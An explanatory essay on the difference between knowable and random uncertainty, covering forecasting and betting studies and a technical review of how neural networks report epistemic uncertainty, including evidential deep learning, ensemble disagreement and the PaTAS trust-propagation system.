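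Extreme probabilities tend to help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Suppose one forecaster always gives the stronger team an 80% chance of winning and another always gives it 60%. If the stronger team wins 90% of the games, their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.18, where lower is better. If it wins only 60%, the scores are 0.28 and 0.24, so the more cautious forecaster does better. Tannenbaum and colleagues likewise found that regarding an event as knowable tended to help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

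### Bets and investments

People also treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently when money is at stake. In 1961 the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, although someone with no information about the mixture has no reason to give either colour a probability above 1/2. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*.

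Ülkümen and colleagues suggest that ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to act when more of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum studied the same distinction in Ellsberg's paradox and conclude that their findings contradict several prominent models of ambiguity aversion, but can fit models in which people's attitude to a bet depends on the source of its uncertainty. If so, knowing that a bet has a probability of 1/2 is not enough to predict whether someone will take it.

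In *Investor Behavior Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Walters, Ülkümen and colleagues studied how investors' views of uncertainty relate to their behavior. According to an early summary of the results, investors who see the market as more knowable diversify less, trade more often and value financial advice more highly. This fits the finding about extreme probabilities, since someone who thinks skill can identify the winners has less reason to spread the risk. But the association can't show whether the belief or the behavior comes first, because people who enjoy trading may come to believe that the market rewards study.

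### A judgement repeated as a fact

Suppose a specialist tells a colleague "I am 80% sure the pump will last the year", and the colleague writes in a report that "there is an 80% probability" that it will. Nobody has inspected the pump again. In Fox and Ülkümen's ratings of the weather sentences, the same change of wording raised the score for objectivity from 2.08 to 3.12. But the specialist's credence has not become objective in any of the four senses. The question is no closer to being settled, the number matches the pump's true risk no better, no second specialist has agreed with it, and new evidence could change it as easily as before.

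The impersonal sentence is sometimes right. If the specialist had relied on records of 500 similar pumps, 80% of which lasted a year, the report would be describing a frequency. But that frequency would have existed before the colleague's sentence, and the sentence is the same with or without such records. A reader can't tell the two cases apart unless the report also gives the specialist's name and grounds, and OMG's standard has places for both.

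The change can also happen when a person reports their own doubt. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Obama later said that "this was still a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden either lived there or did not, so the 55 described what the president and the intelligence agencies knew, but Obama attributed it to the situation.

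Speakers may have reasons to prefer one form over the other. Ülkümen and colleagues mention unpublished work in which participants thought an executive who was "70% sure" that sales would rise was more likely than one who saw "a 70% chance" to be promoted if correct and to be fired if wrong. They also describe unpublished data from the earnings calls of more than 1,000 American-listed companies. Words such as "chance" and "probability" were more common when earnings fell short of forecasts, and words such as "sure" were more common when earnings beat them. Executives might be managing impressions, or they might honestly see bad results as bad luck.

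### Students, fans and trained experts

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student, a sports fan or an online worker, some paid 50 cents for five minutes. They judged rain, caps and basketball, mostly once and without learning how they had done. A weather forecaster who gives probabilities every day and sees the results may have learned to ignore the wording of a question. An intelligence analyst may use "likely" because an official scale requires it, and a colleague who knows the scale would not infer from the word how the analyst reasoned.

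Training could also make some effects stronger. Tannenbaum and colleagues tentatively report that regarding an event as knowable affects people's probability judgments more when they think they know the subject well. In another unpublished study that Ülkümen and colleagues describe, most people preferred sending an essay to a journal whose editor was "80% sure" of publishing it over one whose editor saw "an 80% chance". The preference was much weaker when the speakers were mail clerks. Listeners may therefore give personal confidence the most weight when an expert expresses it, whether or not that expert's confidence has proved accurate in the past.

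The experiments also measured how objective a sentence sounds far more often than how people acted after hearing it. A direct test would give officials the same engineering report, with "I am 80% sure" in some copies and "there is an 80% probability" in others, and compare their decisions. A second test would give specialists the same records, vary the wording of the question, and score their answers against what happened.

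## Tests of neural networks that report their own evidence

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. Researchers can train one copy on 1,000 labelled photographs and another on 40,000, then compare the two. They can't do this with a human specialist, because nobody can make a specialist forget the evidence and form the opinion again from a tenth of it. Some networks also output a figure for their own uncertainty. If enough evidence makes a credence objective in the *matched* or *stable* sense, this figure should fall towards zero as the training set grows, and experimenters can measure whether it does.

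### Evidence from one photograph

A network that classifies images normally outputs a probability for each class, and it can give a wrong class a high probability. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it with quite high probability as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees.

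Their alternative, *evidential deep learning*, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class, which can be any number from zero upwards. Subjective logic, Jøsang's calculus of opinions, turns these amounts into beliefs and leftover uncertainty. With K classes and evidence eₖ for class k,

S = Σ(eₖ + 1)  bₖ = eₖ/S  u = K/S

and the probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S. The numbers eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With two classes, these are Jøsang's formulas for the call log.

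Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits.

| Evidence for cat, dog, rabbit | Beliefs | Leftover uncertainty | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.54, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.68, 0.19, 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.69, 0.20, 0.11 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The first and last rows have the same probabilities, but the first fits a photograph unlike any in the training set, while the last fits a familiar kind of blurry photograph that could show any of the three animals. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated the 1 by more than about 50 degrees, their network's class probabilities fell sharply and its leftover uncertainty rose.

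Unlike the engineers, who counted calls in a log, the network calculates the 70 from a single photograph, and most photographs appear only once in a training set. Whether the 70 behaves like 70 observations depends on the network's training.

### A training score that favours certainty

Training adjusts the weights to lower a score. For each image, the main part of Sensoy and colleagues' score is

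Σ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. They added a penalty on evidence for wrong classes.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* whether scores of this type lead a network to output a reasonable level of uncertainty. They required that uncertainty fall on average as the sample grows, and that the network settle on the true probabilities with unlimited data.

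Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and the network gives heads a probability of 0.7. The error term then averages 0.42 and the variance term is 0.42/(S + 1). The score is their sum, and lower is better. It is 0.452 with S = 12, which corresponds to ten tosses, and 0.420 with S = 1,000,000. The network therefore scores best by outputting unlimited evidence after only ten tosses. Bengs and colleagues proved that without a penalty, complete certainty is the best output for every sample size.

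Later methods usually add a penalty for departing from the flat distribution, multiplied by a weight λ that the programmer chooses. The penalty works like a Bayesian's prior, except that these methods apply it again for every example, so it grows as fast as the evidence.

Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of a true value for epistemic uncertainty. Tosses of a coin can correct a network's estimate of the long-run share of heads, which has a true value, but they can't show that the network's figure for epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

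Their simulations are less conclusive than their argument. They measured the spread of the best distribution in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to 9.97 for a flat distribution. With λ at 0.00001, the spread was 0 after both 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin. With λ at 1, it fell from 9.6 to 3.2, or about 1.6 bits for each tenfold increase in tosses. A range that narrows as 1/√n would give about the same drop, so the simulation seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole data set, as a Bayesian would. The simulations do show that the programmer's choice of λ matters. After 100,000 tosses, the range was about three times as wide with λ at 1 as with λ at 0.1.

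### Changing the amount of data

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in the proofs of two of Bengs and colleagues' three theorems, which had used the wrong entropy for a distribution concentrated on one point. One of the two theorems does not survive the correction. But Shen and colleagues proved a more general result that supports the main criticism. For a large family of evidential methods, training pushes the network's evidence for each class towards

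eₖ = (true probability of class k) / λ

Suppose 70% of photographs similar to a given one show cats, 20% dogs and 10% rabbits. The table gives the output that training aims for.

| λ | Total evidence | Leftover uncertainty | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.615 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.689 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.700 |

The formula does not include the number of training photographs, so with λ at 0.1, even a perfect learner with a billion photographs would have a leftover uncertainty of 0.23, and its probability for cats would stay well below 0.7.

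The theorem describes an ideal network with unlimited data, and a real one might behave differently. Shen and colleagues therefore trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples and measured their accuracy and average epistemic uncertainty on images held back from training. Accuracy rose with more data, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They found the same on artificial data. The networks' aleatory uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the images, changed with λ.

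This is the most direct test of the standard's rule in the evidence so far. The rule links accuracy to reported evidence, but here the networks' answers got closer to the truth while the figure meant to reflect the growing evidence did not change.

The result does not fully cover Sensoy and colleagues' original method. That method's penalty spares evidence for the correct class, unlike the version analysed by Shen and colleagues, whose experiments concentrated on four later methods. The original method has a similar defect, though, because nothing in its score limits the evidence for a photograph with one undisputed label. The evidence can therefore keep growing with further training on that photograph.

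Shen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained 100 ordinary networks, each on a different random 80% of the data, and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the amount of data grew. The method works because it targets a real quantity, which is how much the prediction would change if the training data were different. It therefore measures objectivity in the *stable* sense. It requires 100 extra training runs, and networks that share a flaw would still agree on a wrong answer.

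### Useful without being accurate

Evidential networks had done well in practice, so the critics had to explain why. A common test is to train a network on one collection of images and see whether it is more uncertain about images from another. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and showed them pictures of house numbers. Sensoy and colleagues' method gave a random house number higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in about 96% of pairs. Shen and colleagues' method reached 97%.

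Their explanation is that training makes the total evidence large for familiar images, which leaves it smaller for many unfamiliar ones. An existing type of detector works almost the same way without any theory of evidence. Detection also improved whenever they made λ smaller, which would be odd if λ expressed a reasonable starting belief. With 100 classes instead of ten, the 96% fell to 69%, while a network that imitated an ensemble reached 78%.

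Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, proposed comparing such figures with how much predictions would vary across many networks, each trained on a fresh data set of the same size. They proved that for any source of data, some choice of λ makes an evidential network's output differ from this spread.

Defenders now mostly make the smaller claim that the method works as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which predicts what people click on in lists of results, uses it this way and acknowledges that its training does not in theory lead to the right distribution. Stopping training early keeps the distribution from collapsing to a point. This defence is fair if the user only needs to rank cases by certainty, but it means abandoning the claim that an uncertainty of 0.03 means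 anything by itself.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network learns nothing from images for which it has zero evidence, because the signal that would adjust its weights vanishes. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduces MoDEX, a method whose epistemic uncertainty did fall as its CIFAR-10 training set grew. The paper describes this evidence as qualitative and acknowledges that MoDEX shares the general limitations of evidential methods. Falling uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient, because it could still fall too fast or too slowly for the amount of data.

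### Telling the two kinds apart

Other methods compare several networks, and *JUCAL* (2026) describes the idea behind them. Suppose three networks classify a photograph. If each gives cat, dog and rabbit a probability of 1/3, they agree that the photograph is ambiguous, and the uncertainty is aleatory. If the first is certain of cat, the second of dog and the third of rabbit, the uncertainty is epistemic. The average probabilities are 1/3 in both cases. Researchers split the uncertainty with

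H(average prediction) = average H + disagreement

where H is the entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. In both cases the left side is 1.58 bits. The first case puts all of it in the average entropy, which counts as aleatory, and the second puts all of it in the disagreement, which counts as epistemic.

In theory, the formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty perfectly, but trained networks do not. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented a wide range of methods and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No method gave two estimates that each tracked only one kind of uncertainty. According to *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), some overlap is unavoidable because training sets represent noisy cases less well, which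 also increases the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes earlier findings of "epistemic collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the network grows. Somebody who saw that estimate reach zero could easily conclude that the evidence was sufficient, even though only the network's size had changed.

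*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a clean separation between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Its networks first predict concepts that people can understand and then use them to classify. Disagreement between networks was related to wrong predictions, while the aleatory estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong ones. The aleatory estimate instead followed disagreement among the people who labelled the data, but only where the data recorded that disagreement. The separation therefore seems to depend on giving the network a second source of information about ambiguity.

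Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 partly artificial data sets for which they know the exact belief that a Bayesian should reach, so the estimates can be checked against correct values. This is compatible with the claim by Bengs and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty has no true value, because the values in these data sets are correct for an observer with a particular starting belief and are therefore still subjective.

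### A kind of uncertainty that more data cannot reduce

Part of the confusion comes from the definitions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Under one, it is the disagreement term in the formula above, and under the other, it is whatever uncertainty vanishes as training data grow.

The proof uses a hidden fact that cannot be learned from ordinary data. Suppose a machine's maker once tossed a coin to decide whether its red lamp would mean "faulty" or "sound", and the machine's records show only when the lamp came on. An observer has a credence of 1/2 that red means faulty. The meaning is fixed, so the uncertainty is not aleatory, and looking inside the machine would resolve it. But a million more records would leave the credence at 1/2.

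According to the paper, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the kind of evidence available as well as on the uncertainty itself. Similarly, only taking items apart could have helped the two observers of the factory detector. "Enough evidence" in OMG's rule is therefore incomplete unless a model also records what kind of evidence the modeller could collect.

Some work in machine learning also supports Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the modeller. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split a modelling convention, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats reducibility as dependent on what one counts as knowledge.

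### Trust that converges to what people put in

Evidential networks treat their training data as reliable. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cases where the data may be faulty. The system runs beside a network and attaches a subjective-logic opinion to every input, weight and output. Each opinion consists of trust, distrust and uncertainty about whether reliable evidence supports that value. Ouattara and colleagues stress that the trust in an output is not the probability that the output is correct.

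At each step, PaTAS weakens the opinion about an input according to the trust in the weight applied to that input, then averages the results. Suppose a fully trusted input is multiplied by a weight with trust 0.6 and uncertainty 0.4. PaTAS counts half of the uncertainty as trust, so the result has trust 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2.

The opinions about weights come from training. A small correction to a weight counts in its favour and a large one counts against it, and the user sets the threshold between them. If a unit in the network has 18 incoming weights, of which 16 receive small corrections and two receive large ones, the opinion is

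(16, 2, 2)/20 = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)

where the last 2 is a fixed allowance for uncertainty. PaTAS adjusts this opinion for the trust in the training labels and then uses the result, q, to revise the opinion about each weight. If b is trust and u is uncertainty, the revision is

new b = (b·u_q + b_q·u)/(u + u_q)  new u = 2u·u_q/(u + u_q)

Suppose the labels are fully trusted, so that q is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and a weight starts with an uncertainty of 1. Over the first three revisions, its trust rises to 0.73, 0.77 and 0.79, and its uncertainty falls to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.11. With further revisions, trust approaches 0.8 and uncertainty approaches 0.1.

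Ouattara and colleagues proved that this rule always converges to q if q stays the same and the weight's opinion starts with some uncertainty. The remaining gap eventually shrinks by about half at each step. But q is the opinion that the system receives, whether or not that opinion is true. If somebody wrongly marked bad labels as trustworthy, the trust would converge just as smoothly. The uncertainty also stops at 0.1 however long training goes on, whereas in a log of independent calls it would keep falling. The result is objective only in the *stable* sense. In real training q varies between batches of examples, and the trust settled into a narrow band instead of a single value.

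A second step in the same system gives distrust much more weight. It multiplies opinions so that distrust accumulates. By that step alone, a distrust of 1% in every batch would grow to about 95% after 300 batches. Ouattara and colleagues intend this as a safety feature.

PaTAS can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. In one experiment, a third of the training images of handwritten digits had a small patch in the corner, and the team had swapped the labels of the patched 6s and 9s. The trained network recognised ordinary 3s and 6s about equally well (98.0% and 97.6% accuracy), but PaTAS gave a trust of 0.88 for 3s and 0.50 for 6s. The low trust for 6s is a useful warning, although the team had already set PaTAS to distrust the patches and the swapped labels.

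The level of trust also depends on settings. On fully trusted data from 569 breast tumour samples, it was 0.62 with one threshold for large corrections and 0.88 with another, though the network and its accuracy were the same.

A test with deliberately wrong labels shows how much PaTAS's results depend on the opinions that people supply. When the team gave PaTAS no information about the labels, trust was 0.998 with clean labels and 0.68 whether 10%, 30% or 50% of them were wrong, so it reflected the presence of errors but not how common they were. When the team supplied opinions that included the true error rate, trust fell to 0.95, 0.87 and 0.81 at those three rates.
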